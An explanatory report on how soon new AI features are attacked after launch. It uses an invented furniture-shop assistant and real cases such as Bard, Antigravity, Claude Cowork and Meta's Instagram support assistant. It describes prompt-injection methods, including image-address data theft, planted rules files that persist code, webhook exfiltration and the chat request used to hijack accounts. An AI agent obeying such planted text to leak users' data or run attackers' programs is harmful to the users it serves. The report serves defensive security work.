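# How Quickly New AI Features Are Attacked, and What Companies Should Test Before Launch

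## What is being timed when people say AI features are attacked sooner?

An AI feature is a function in a product or internal system that relies on a language model, a program that generates text. Examples include support assistants, coding agents and document search. Researchers and criminals both attack such features, and press coverage often gives the speed of the attacks as a single number of hours or days. Those numbers measure different intervals. Some start at launch, when people outside the building team can first use the feature, including in a public preview. Others start when somebody publishes a flaw in the software that runs the feature. The interval may end when a researcher shows, without causing harm, that an attack works, when a theft occurs, or when the company notices the theft.

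### The parts of an AI feature

Larkfield, an invented online furniture shop, adds an assistant that answers customers' emails. The assistant has five parts, each of which gives an attacker a different way in: the model, the instructions Larkfield gives it, the data it reads, the tools it can use and the ordinary software around them.

Larkfield, like many companies, rents its model from a developer and cannot see how the developer trained it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes attackers who tamper with training data or a finished model to plant a backdoor, a word or phrase that later triggers behaviour they chose. Such a backdoor can survive further training by the company that builds on the model.

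The instructions are in a system prompt, which is text that the software puts before the other text the model receives. Larkfield's prompt includes instructions to be brief and never to discuss other people's orders. Any customer who can message the assistant can try to persuade it to repeat the prompt or disobey it.

The data include order records, help pages, and customers' emails with their attachments. An attacker who works through these data may never use the assistant. NIST calls the ability to change a document or web page that a model will later read "resource control." Anyone with an email address has a version of this control at Larkfield, because the assistant reads customers' emails.

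Tools are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model's output calls for them. Larkfield's assistant has tools to look up an order, change a delivery address and issue a refund. An AI system that takes actions through tools is an agent, so a version of the assistant that only drafted replies for staff to send would not be one. An agent works in a loop. The software sends text to the model, reads the output, runs any function the output names, and adds the result to the text for the next round, so a sentence planted in an email can influence a refund several rounds later. Google's *SAIF risk map components*, a guide to the parts of an AI system and their risks, adds that each connection to another system increases the damage a successful attack could do.

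All this is surrounded by ordinary software: a web server, a login page, a database, and the open-source libraries that connect the model to its tools. NIST points out that AI is software and inherits software's usual weaknesses, including those in third-party code. An attacker who finds a hole in the login page doesn't need to attack the model. Google also filters both the model's input and its output. The output needs a filter because other software may act on it. If Larkfield's website displays the model's reply unchecked, an attacker who controls the reply controls part of the page.

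### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of a translation app. The developer tells the model to translate the following text into French, and the app pastes the user's words directly after that instruction. If the user types an order to ignore the task and print a taunt, the model receives both instructions as one continuous passage and may follow the user's.

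A prompt injection is indirect when it arrives in a web page, email or file that the model reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model treats the line as an instruction.

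A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce what its safety rules forbid. For example, a user might persuade a chatbot to play a character who has no rules, then ask that character the forbidden question. People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and an attacker may combine the techniques, but they tend to harm different people. The user types a jailbreak, whereas a third party writes the text of an indirect injection, which NIST notes often harms the user.

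OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, published its current list for language-model applications in August 2026 and put prompt injection first for the third year in a row. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes the number of recorded incidents as relatively low. Both can be true because a flaw can be easy to demonstrate and still have few known victims.

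### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Developers of older software solved a similar problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and a badly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the customer's entry, so the database never interprets the entry as a command. A language model, David C explains, makes no such distinction between instructions and data. It receives Larkfield's system prompt, a customer's email and the attached PDF as one run of text and predicts the next token from all of it.

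Developers label each stretch of text a model reads as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and they intend each label to carry a different degree of authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether those labels hold inside the model. They trained simple classifiers, called role probes, on the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Every training passage appeared under each label in turn, so the probes had to rely on the label's effect on those numbers rather than on the wording. The researchers then ran the probes on text whose style didn't match its label. The probes classified text that sounded like a user's request as coming from the user, even when it was labeled as a tool's output.

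The researchers also made many attempts to get an agent to leak data. The injected commands almost never worked where the probes measured the least confusion, and worked more than half the time where they measured the most. Probes need access to a model's internals, so the evidence for closed commercial models comes from how they behave under attack.

The result bears on how a model resists an attack. The model might recognise that a command came from a web page and so has no authority, in which case the wording would not matter. Or it might match the command to attacks from its training, so a new wording can get through. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences rely on this matching.

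David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be closed off the way SQL injection was. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also states that labels and written warnings "do not create a hard security boundary", but it treats building a real boundary as a research problem and lists candidate designs, including a policy engine outside the model that decides which content may authorise an action. Neither source proves whether a fix is possible, and a company that launches a feature now has to plan without one.

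David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. The worst outcome of an injection is then whatever the attacker could do by using the agent's tools directly. Larkfield should assume that anyone with an email address could issue refunds, and should set limits in ordinary code, such as a rule that the assistant can open or change only the orders of the account that wrote in.

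Any feature that reads strangers' text has this weakness on launch day, so the time until somebody first demonstrates it depends a good deal on how soon a skilled person tries.

### Four intervals in one story

Headlines conflate four different intervals. Real cases exist for each, but an invented example can include all four. In this example, Larkfield opens its assistant to a tenth of its customers on Monday 2 March 2026, without the rule about accounts. This is a launch because strangers can use the assistant, even though the company calls it a preview.

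On 3 March a security researcher emails the assistant a PDF with hidden text. The assistant replies with the delivery address on a second account, which also belongs to the researcher. This is a demonstration, which proves that someone can use a flaw but harms no victim. Larkfield hears about it privately and adds a filter that blocks the researcher's wording.

On 20 April a thief sends an email that makes the same request in different words, and the assistant redirects another customer's armchair to the thief's address. David C warns against such filters because an attacker can rephrase an injection endlessly. The theft is malicious exploitation, which means the use of a flaw against real users or systems.

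At 9 a.m. on 11 May, the volunteers who maintain an open-source library that Larkfield uses publish a security advisory, a public notice that describes a flaw, the affected versions and the fix. The flaw lets outsiders run commands on servers that use any version before 2.4. At 9 p.m. that day, a security firm's honeypot, a decoy server that records attacks, logs the first attempt to use the flaw. Larkfield installs version 2.4 the next day, before anyone has tried the flaw on its servers.

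On 1 June a Larkfield accountant, puzzled by a rise in claims for missing furniture, traces the losses to the email of 20 April.

| Interval | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to first demonstration | 2 March, preview opens | 3 March, researcher's PDF | 1 day | Testing before launch |
| Launch to first malicious exploitation | 2 March, preview opens | 20 April, stolen armchair | 49 days | Testing before launch |
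| Disclosure to first exploitation attempt | 11 May, 9:00, advisory | 11 May, 21:00, honeypot | 12 hours | Patching |
| First exploitation to detection | 20 April, stolen armchair | 1 June, accountant | 42 days | Monitoring |

A journalist could truthfully write that Larkfield's assistant was broken in a day or that criminals needed seven weeks to break it. "Attacked within 12 hours" would also be accurate, but that figure is unrelated to the assistant's launch. The flaw may have been in the library for years, and the only machine anyone attacked was a decoy.

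The 49-day figure has its own weakness, which is that nobody could have calculated it before 1 June. A survey of AI features on 31 May would have listed Larkfield's assistant as never exploited. Launch-to-exploitation time ends at the first *known* malicious exploitation, so a company that does not look for attacks will appear to have a safe product. The recorded date of a demonstration can also be late. If the researcher had waited until the end of March to publish, a count from public reports would give about four weeks instead of one day.

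Published measures separate these events differently. *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, a model from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, distinguishes between when a working method of attack becomes public and when someone observes an attack, and doesn't assume that either causes the other. It also distinguishes between when the public learns of a flaw, when a fix is ready, and when someone deploys it. The vendor of a hosted service can deploy a fix as soon as it is ready, and the public may never learn that the flaw existed. Larkfield's injection problem, for example, has no advisory, so it has no disclosure-to-exploitation time. Figures for that interval will mostly describe software that customers install themselves.

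"Exploited" also needs careful definition. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. According to SecurityWeek, CISA counts a failed attempt, even one against a honeypot, as active exploitation, but does not count scanning or a researcher's proof-of-concept code. By that standard, the library flaw counts as exploited on the evening of 11 May, even without a victim, but the researcher's PDF would not count.

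Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes a widely quoted "time-to-exploit" figure. According to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, it is measured from the release of a patch, not the launch of a product, and is negative when exploitation comes before the patch. The standard term for the time from first exploitation to detection is dwell time, which SecurityWeek defines as the number of days an attacker is present before the victim detects the intrusion. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports the two measures separately, and either can change without the other.

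### Which interval matters to which decision

The two intervals that start at launch are relevant to testing before launch. When demonstrations come within a day, a company cannot count on having a month after launch to find its own mistakes, even if it releases the feature as a preview. The usual form of pre-launch testing is red teaming, in which a company attacks its own system, with people or software, to find flaws before others do. Larkfield's engineers could have spent February sending the assistant emails designed to trick it. If 6 of 200 had obtained a refund, the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal, would have been 3%. Larkfield could also have required its head of security to review that figure before the assistant gained the power to issue refunds. A required decision of this kind, based on stated evidence, is called a release gate. The time to first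 malicious exploitation gives an idea of how long a missed flaw may exist before it harms customers. Larkfield could have used the 48 days between the researcher's email and the theft to install a proper limit instead of a filter.

The time between disclosure and exploitation determines how quickly a company needs to patch. Red teaming the assistant in February would have done little about an advisory that appeared in May. It mattered more that Larkfield knew it used the library and had somebody free to update it the next day.

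The interval from exploitation to detection depends on monitoring. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every use of a tool. Failed tool calls deserve particular attention, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right. Kutscher advises companies to keep logs well beyond the customary 90 days, since some intruders stay hidden for longer than that. If Larkfield had deleted its logs after 30 days, the accountant could not have found the email of 20 April, and the company would have thought the first theft happened later than it did.

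## How soon after launch do researchers break new AI products?

Security researchers have demonstrated attacks on several well-known AI products within a day or two of launch. They did this with a feature of Google's chatbot in 2023, and with coding agents and an AI browser in 2025. Other flaws took months or years to find, but those cases get less attention.

### Bard, Gemini CLI and Atlas

In September 2023 Google added Extensions to Bard, the chatbot it now calls Gemini. Extensions let Bard read a user's emails and documents, some of which come from strangers. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes an attack he developed with two colleagues. They wrote a Google Doc with instructions for Bard to display an image and put the first words of the user's conversation in the image's web address. The user's browser then requested the image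 automatically, which sent those words to the attacker. Google allowed images only from approved addresses, but these included its own domains, and Rehberger found that anyone could host a small script on one of them.

The figure of less than 24 hours comes from *How a Prompt Injection Vulnerability Led to Data Exfiltration*, by Singh, a director at HackerOne. HackerOne runs bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Rehberger doesn't give a number of hours, but he reported the flaw on 19 September, the day Google launched Extensions. He had a head start because he first tested Bard on YouTube videos with injections that he had already posted. Google confirmed a fix on 19 October, when Rehberger asked about it, so the repair took at most 30 days.

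Google released Gemini CLI, a coding agent that developers use by typing commands, on 25 June 2025. Two days later Tracebit, a security company, reported that a file in a downloaded project could make the agent run hidden commands on the developer's computer. Google released a fix on 25 July.

On 21 October 2025, OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can read pages and act on them. Within days, several researchers showed that they could manipulate the agent. According to Fortune (2025), a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link were enough. OpenAI has since said that some of these attack methods will probably persist. It can block particular attacks on Atlas but has not fixed the underlying problem.

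### Antigravity

Google released Antigravity, its program for writing software with AI agents, on 18 November 2025. *Google Antigravity* (Willison, 2025), a post from the same day, confirms the date. The announcement on Google's developer blog is dated 20 November (Google, 2025). The security company Mindgard reported a serious flaw on 19 November, so counting from the blog post would put the report before the launch.

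Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) describes an attack on Antigravity that starts with a folder of source code from a stranger. Such a folder can include a file of rules for the agent, and Antigravity's system prompt required the model to follow those rules without exception. Mindgard wrote rules that made the agent copy a settings file into a folder that Antigravity reads whenever it starts. The settings file could name any program, and Antigravity would then run it at every start, even after the developer had uninstalled and reinstalled the product. For the attack to work, the developer only had to mark the stranger's folder as trusted and send the agent a message, which could be as simple as "Hi".

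Google closed Mindgard's report on 21 November with the status "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". Mindgard objected, and Google reopened the report the same day. Mindgard published its findings on 25 November, and later that day Google replied that its product team would decide whether a fix was needed.

No reliable source gives a date for the fix. Mindgard's disclosure record, *Google Antigravity IDE Persistent Code Execution* (2025), lists dates for discovery, report and publication, but not for a fix. An older Mindgard page, *Google Antigravity* (2025), dates the fix to 15 November, three days before the product launched, so its dates are probably leftover template text.

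Another reported date, 28 February 2026, is when Google marked a different flaw as fixed. Lisichkin (2026), in *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*, describes how his company, Pillar Security, used Antigravity's file-search tool to run code. Pillar reported the flaw on 7 January. Agentpedia's *Antigravity Security Guide* (2026), an unofficial guide updated in March, still listed Mindgard's flaw as not completely fixed. According to a reply to Erick_Joseph in *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Google added security checks in June. The folders given as examples in the reply do not include the one that Mindgard's attack changed.

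Rehberger also tested Antigravity in its first week, and some of the weaknesses he found predated the product. Google had built Antigravity on code licensed from Windsurf, another AI coding tool. His Embrace The Red article *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes five weaknesses, several of which he had reported to Windsurf in May 2025. One leaked data through an image address, as in the Bard attack. Another let attackers write instructions in invisible characters that Gemini models can read. He had first reported that weakness to Google when Gemini was still called Bard.

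When a product inherits such a flaw, the time from launch to demonstration mostly depends on how long a researcher takes to retry an old attack. Google could have used Rehberger's published descriptions to run the same attacks before launch.

### Why Google called some flaws known or intended

Google's bug bounty pays only the first person to report a technical flaw. Its public list of known issues for Antigravity included the agent leaking data and running commands after reading untrusted text, so further reports of those problems did not earn a reward. Willison (2025) notes in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* that Google said it was working to fix them. He also quotes a researcher known as P1njc70r, who had reported a data leak that Google marked as intended behaviour.

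Google gave Mindgard two different answers about its report. It marked the report "intended", meaning that the product works as designed, but wrote in the accompanying message that it already knew about the issue. A known issue may be a mistake that the company means to fix.

There is a reasonable case for Google's approach. No developer can yet stop prompt injection completely, so outsiders could submit endless variations of one weakness and expect payment for each. Opening a stranger's code carries some risk in any editor, and Google warned users about data leaks when they first opened Antigravity and asked whether they trusted a folder before the agent would work in it.

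Mindgard disputes that the flaw it found was on the list. It argues that the agent was following a rules file, which Antigravity treats as a legitimate source of instructions, so the attack was not a prompt injection. The damage also went beyond leaked data, since the attacker's program kept running at every start. Google's list invited reports of attacks that ran code even when the user had turned off automatic commands, and Mindgard's attack worked with automatic commands off. Mindgard also considers it meaningless to ask users whether they trust a folder, because the agent does not work in a folder they decline to trust.

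On 25 November Google broadened the wording of its list without telling Mindgard. The new wording covered more ways of leaking data, but Mindgard says it still did not describe the flaw.

Mindgard has the stronger argument about the flaw it found, especially because Google had asked for reports of that kind. Its decision to publish is harder to judge. Google had reopened the report four days before the article appeared, and the article gave attackers a working method before a fix existed. But users could protect themselves only once they knew about the problem, and Mindgard explained which file to check.

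The disagreement about data leaks is over how much a warning can achieve. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack that hides instructions in tiny type on a web page offering a programming guide. Antigravity's agent collected passwords and code from the developer's files and sent them out by opening a web address. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI suppliers, finds it implausible that users would catch this, because Antigravity encourages them to run several agents in the background and its recommended settings let the agent choose when to ask for approval. PromptArmor didn't report the attack to Google because Google had already acknowledged the risk.

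Google could have stopped part of PromptArmor's attack by removing one website from a default list, without solving prompt injection. Antigravity's browser could open only approved sites, but the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and record what others send to it. According to Agentpedia, the site was still on the list in March 2026.

Google did accept other reports, and it paid Pillar for the file-search flaw. *The Space Race* (Magid and Kupchik, 2026) describes how Antigravity on Mac computers exposed a user's login token to others on the same network. Google paid the researchers for that report and fixed the flaw in January 2026. It declined their report of a way to steal the token from the computer's memory, because the attacker would already need access to the machine. Companies commonly decline reports for this reason, though Magid and Kupchik argue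 that the stolen token could help an intruder hide malicious actions behind Antigravity's own process.

### Products launched in 2026

Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer, on 12 January 2026. Two days later PromptArmor published an attack in which a document with hidden instructions made the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's account. This too was an inherited flaw, since Rehberger had reported the underlying weakness in Anthropic's Claude chatbot in 2025. Anthropic had warned users about prompt injection when it launched the preview.

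ChatGPT's Workspace Agents let employees build agents that connect to services such as Outlook and Slack. The security company Zenity Labs found that an attacker could put instructions for a new agent into an ordinary-looking ChatGPT link. When a logged-in employee clicked the link, ChatGPT opened the agent builder and submitted the instructions automatically. The attack only worked if the employee had already connected at least one service. According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), the resulting agent had the employee's access, with its approval steps switched off.

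*Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions, and had detected no abuse. Second-hand accounts describe a quick repair. ThreatCluster's *AgentForger* (2026), an automated news summary that uses Zenity's name for the flaw, reports that OpenAI fixed it within four days of hearing from Zenity. Aviatrix, another security vendor, dates the fix to 8 June or earlier. Zenity went public on 23 July, so dating the discovery from the press release would place it at least six weeks too late. The time from launch to discovery remains unknown without a firm launch date for the feature.

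### Flaws that took longer to find

Microsoft began selling Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents, to large businesses on 1 November 2023. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security published EchoLeak, an attack that hid instructions in an email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak internal data without the employee clicking anything. The attack sent the data out through an image address and used Microsoft's own services to get past its list of approved addresses. The Bard attack, which worked in much the same way, had been public since 2023, so a well-known technique and a prominent product evidently did not guarantee quick discovery.

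SearchLeak, a later flaw in the same product, used a link that carried a prompt. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* had described this kind of weakness in ChatGPT in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT came out. Zenity then found a version of the weakness in Workspace Agents.

Another slow discovery involved Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant that Anthropic first previewed in August 2025. In July 2026, when the product had been available for almost eleven months, Manifold Security showed that any other browser extension could make it read a user's emails by faking a mouse click, which the assistant did not check. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) included this finding in a report that four teams had broken AI agents in ten days, but the ten days were the period in which the research was published.

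A flaw discovered late may not have been present at launch, because companies keep changing these products and a new connection or setting can introduce a weakness that earlier tests could not have found. Either way, a month without reported flaws is poor evidence that a product is safe. Antigravity had been under intense scrutiny for seven weeks when Pillar reported a flaw that bypassed its strictest security mode.

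The table lists the cases with more reliable dates in order of launch, with Workspace Agents at the end. Where only the date of a report or publication is known, the discovery may have been earlier.

| Product | Launch | Demonstration | What the flaw allowed | Vendor's answer | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard Extensions | 19 September 2023 | Under 24 hours, according to Singh | Theft of chat history | Accepted | Confirmed 19 October 2023 |
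| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | 1 November 2023 | Published June 2025 | Theft of company data | Accepted | 2025, before publication |
| Gemini CLI | 25 June 2025 | Reported 27 June 2025 | Hidden commands on a developer's computer | Accepted | 25 July 2025 |
| Atlas | 21 October 2025 | Within days | Manipulation of the agent | Some attack methods likely to remain | No single fix |
| Antigravity (Mindgard's flaw) | 18 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | Attacker's program runs at every start | Closed as intended, then reopened | No reliable date |
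| Antigravity (Pillar's flaw) | 18 November 2025 | Reported 7 January 2026 | Attacker's code runs through file search | Accepted, with a reward | 28 February 2026 |
| Claude Cowork | 12 January 2026 | Published 14 January 2026 | Theft of a user's files | Had warned of prompt injection | Not established |
| ChatGPT Workspace Agents | Not established | Published 23 July 2026 | New agent with an employee's access | Accepted | By 8 June 2026, according to Aviatrix |

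Repairs usually took longer than the fastest discoveries. Google fixed the Gemini CLI flaw 28 days after it was reported and the flaw Pillar reported after 52. Workspace Agents was an exception, reportedly fixed in four days, perhaps because OpenAI could remove the vulnerable part of the link on its own servers. A company that relies on outsiders to find its flaws should therefore expect at least one of them to know how to exploit a flaw for some weeks before the company fixes it.

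### Who gets into the table

Most of the people who reported these flaws benefit from the attention. Mindgard, PromptArmor, Pillar and Zenity sell security products or services, and finding a flaw within a day of a Google launch is good advertising. This doesn't make the dates false. Mindgard, for example, published its report number and quoted Google's replies, which Google could easily contradict. The commercial interest has more effect on which products researchers examine, which findings they promote and how they describe them.

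*Google's Hot New AI Coding Tool Was Hacked A Day After Launch* (406 Ventures, 2025) is a venture-capital firm's repost of a news story about Mindgard's finding. The word "hacked" in the headline suggests that somebody broke into Google or its customers, but Mindgard had made a harmless program write a line of text to a file.

Even official-looking records can blur this distinction. OECD's *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Google's Antigravity AI IDE Patched*, an entry in its database of AI incidents, classifies Pillar's finding as a "realized security incident" in an AI-generated explanation. Pillar's proof was opening the calculator on a test computer. A researcher who counted incidents from this database would record that demonstration as an attack.

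SecurityWeek's *Google Antigravity in Crosshairs of Security Researchers, Cybercriminals* reports that criminals used Antigravity's popularity to spread malware. That scam would work even if the product had no flaws. Criminals did exploit Meta's AI support assistant to steal accounts, which is a different kind of evidence from anything in the table.

The larger problem is that many cases never reach the press. Researchers rarely announce that they spent a week on a product and found nothing. Suppose companies launch 300 AI features in a year. Researchers break 5 of them on the first day and 60 more over the following months, fail to break 35, and never examine the other 200. Reports about the first 5 would suggest that new features are usually broken within a day, although fewer than 2% were. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

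The table also leaves out private reports. The researcher who tricked Larkfield's assistant in a day told only Larkfield, so the case would not appear in any public list. A product's absence from the table does not mean it resisted attack, whether it is a small company's chatbot or one of the personal agents launched in 2026, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse.

Famous products also attract more skilled attackers. At least four individuals or teams published attacks on Antigravity within about a week of its launch, and some had tools and old exploits ready. A furniture shop's assistant may have the same weaknesses and go unexamined for a year. The table therefore shows how soon a prominent product can be broken, but not how long it typically takes for AI features in general.

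### Has the interval shortened since 2023?

These cases don't show that the time researchers need to break new AI products has shrunk. Researchers needed less than a day to attack Bard in 2023. The quickest attacks since then took about a day for Antigravity and two days for Gemini CLI and Claude Cowork. The differences are too small to mean much, particularly as some of the dates mark a discovery and others a report or a publication. The time also had little room to shrink because it was already under a day.

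Researchers may now break a larger share of new products on the first day, or break them with less effort, without these figures changing. To find out, somebody would have to attack a broad sample of launches each year, spend a similar amount of time on each, and publish the failed attacks along with the successful ones. The UK AI Security Institute's measurements of how long it takes to develop a jailbreak come closer to this than any collection of launch-day stories.

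The possible damage from these attacks has increased more clearly than their speed. The Bard attack stole part of a conversation. The attacks on Gemini CLI and Antigravity could run an attacker's programs on a developer's computer, and the one on Workspace Agents could leave an agent running inside a company with an employee's access. These are different kinds of product, and the newer ones have more tools, so the comparison doesn't show that developers have become more careless.

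## What happened when criminals exploited Meta's AI support assistant?

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to send password resets to their own email addresses. This is one of the few attacks on a new AI feature with official dates, because Meta, which owns Instagram, reported it to authorities in several US states.

### Launch, first theft and discovery

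Meta began testing the assistant on Facebook in December 2025 and launched it more widely on both Facebook and Instagram on 19 March 2026, according to an update to Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025). In its announcement, Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish" and included password resets in the list of tasks it could perform. Most of the listed features were due to reach Instagram later. But Meta had already started offering the assistant, in selected cases, to people in the US and Canada who were locked out of either service.

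The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give 17 April as the date of the breach and 31 May as the date Meta discovered it.

| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first known exploitation | 19 March to 17 April | 29 days |
| First known exploitation to detection | 17 April to 31 May | 44 days |
| Launch to detection | 19 March to 31 May | 73 days |

The 29-day figure is less certain than the official dates imply, because Meta hasn't said when Instagram users first got the help for locked-out users that the attackers used. Meta had started to offer this help by 19 March. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) quotes internal Meta documents that call the part Meta later paused an "ongoing experiment", without giving a start date.

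The date of the first theft is also uncertain. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), citing the news site 404 Media, reports that people on the messaging app Telegram had been discussing the flaw since March. They may not have been using it yet, but if they were already stealing accounts then, the first theft came at most 12 days after the March launch, and Meta took at least two months to notice.

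It is also unclear what happened on 17 April. In its *Notice of security incident* (2026), Meta told affected users that a bug may have let intruders in between 17 April and 31 May. The first date could be when an attacker first used the bug or when Meta's engineers introduced it. If the engineers introduced it then, the Telegram users must have been discussing something else in March.

Meta has not explained how it discovered the attack. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that instructions spread through several Telegram channels on 31 May, the day Meta discovered it, and that vandals defaced prominent accounts that weekend. Meta may therefore have learned of the attack from the attackers' publicity. Counting the reset links sent to addresses that did not belong to the account might have revealed it sooner, because there should have been none, and Meta's figures imply an average of up to about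 460 suspect resets a day. However, the daily numbers are not public, and most of the thefts may have come in the last few days.

### How the attackers took over an account

Krebs on Security describes a video in which pro-Iran hackers showed the method. The attacker first used a VPN, a service that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to appear to be near the target's home. They then requested a password reset for the target's account, chose to chat with the assistant, and asked it to link the account to a new email address. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* quotes a message that began "Just link my new email address", gave the target's username and the attacker's email address, and ended with a thank you.

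The assistant sent a one-time code to the new address, and the attacker could use that code to set a new password. The technology site TechCrunch confirmed that the mailbox in the video had received a code, according to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot*.

A code of this kind proves only that somebody can read a particular mailbox. That is evidence that they own the account if the mailbox was already linked to it, but not otherwise. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the company's system should have compared the address the person gave with the one on the account and rejected the request if they differed. The system didn't do this properly and sent a reset link to the stranger's address.

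The VPN mattered because Meta used location as a sign of identity. Meta wrote in December that its systems were getting better at recognising a user's usual device and familiar places. In the March announcement, it described an AI system that had stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. A VPN hides the new location. Meta has not said whether that system checked the resets in this attack.

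Two-factor authentication stopped the attackers from logging in. An account with this setting requires a password and a second proof of identity, usually a short code from the owner's phone. The reset gave the attacker a new password but not the second proof. The hackers who released the video said that their method failed against such accounts. Engadget later corrected its article to say that attackers could request resets for protected accounts but could not get into them.

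### How many accounts, and whose

Meta told Maine that 20,225 people were affected. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta said it counted 37 people there because someone had reset their passwords through the tool, they did not have two-factor authentication, and an intruder had probably entered their accounts. Meta calls this count an upper bound because some of these people may have used the tool to get back into their own accounts.

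The internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw give a larger figure of about 34,000 affected accounts, 20,000 of which attackers breached. Isaac and Tan do not explain the difference. The other 14,000 may be accounts where somebody obtained a reset but could not log in, which would fit Meta's method of counting. The documents also list more than 3,500 accounts whose usernames the attackers took and changed. Few owners would change their username while recovering an account, so the number of real thefts is probably between 3,500 and 20,225.

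The upper bound covers only accounts that fit Meta's criteria and dates, so it would exclude any theft in March or from an account with two-factor authentication.

Many of the attackers wanted the usernames themselves, because collectors pay for short ones. The hackers behind the video claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total. Others wanted an audience and posted pro-Iran messages from the account of a senior US Space Force official and from the Obama White House account, which had not posted since 2017. Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the Obama account but disputed that they had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026).

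An intruder could also read private messages, phone numbers and dates of birth. Meta says it does not know what information, if any, the attackers looked at.

### Meta's response

Meta says it disabled the tool on 31 May, the day it discovered the attack, and cancelled every reset link the faulty code had produced. It then locked the affected accounts until their owners proved their identity, and told them to choose new passwords. Meta also promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems across its other services. By 12 June it was telling users it had fixed the bug.

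According to the documents seen by Isaac and Tan, Meta decided to leave all its products on and pause only one experiment, called "IG Forgot Password Chat". This fits the account that uses the word "disabled" if that experiment was the only route to the faulty code. In September 2026, Meta's *Customer support* page still advertised the assistant's help with passwords and account recovery and did not mention the breach. Meta has not published a date for relaunching the paused experiment.

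Meta's spokesman Andy Stone announced on Monday 1 June that the company had resolved the problem, but on Tuesday more people reported losing their accounts, and Telegram users claimed that the method still worked. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports one Telegram channel's claim that Meta had only removed a button from the app, and that people could still reach the assistant by sending requests directly to Meta's servers.

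Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, said that she lost a second account after the announced fix, even though the account had two-factor authentication. This contradicts what both Meta and the hackers said. Her report deserves some weight, given her expertise, but nobody has published evidence of how the attacker got in. Some of the other reports may be false alarms, because Meta was locking accounts and sending reset notices at the time, which worried users could easily mistake for another attack.

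### Was the chatbot to blame?

Meta told the attorneys general that its tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path", meaning another part of the software. Stone likewise blamed failed checks in Meta's internal systems and said the AI agent was not at fault.

Critics blame Meta for giving a chatbot power over account recovery. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls" (*Analysis-High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, 2026). Willison argues that a support bot should never be able to complete an account takeover in one step (*Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, 2026). Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, compares chatbots to human support staff, whom a persuasive caller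 can also talk into giving access to someone else's account.

Experts who spoke to Reuters called the attack prompt injection, but Willison thinks it hardly qualifies. The published messages support his view. In them, the attackers asked for a service that Meta had built the assistant to provide and lied about whose account it was. The messages contain no hidden text and no order to ignore earlier instructions.

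Meta is probably right about the immediate cause. Code that sends a password reset should reject a stranger's address whether the request comes from a chatbot, a web form or an employee. A model that rejected suspicious requests more often might have stopped some attackers, but they could have reworded the request and tried again.

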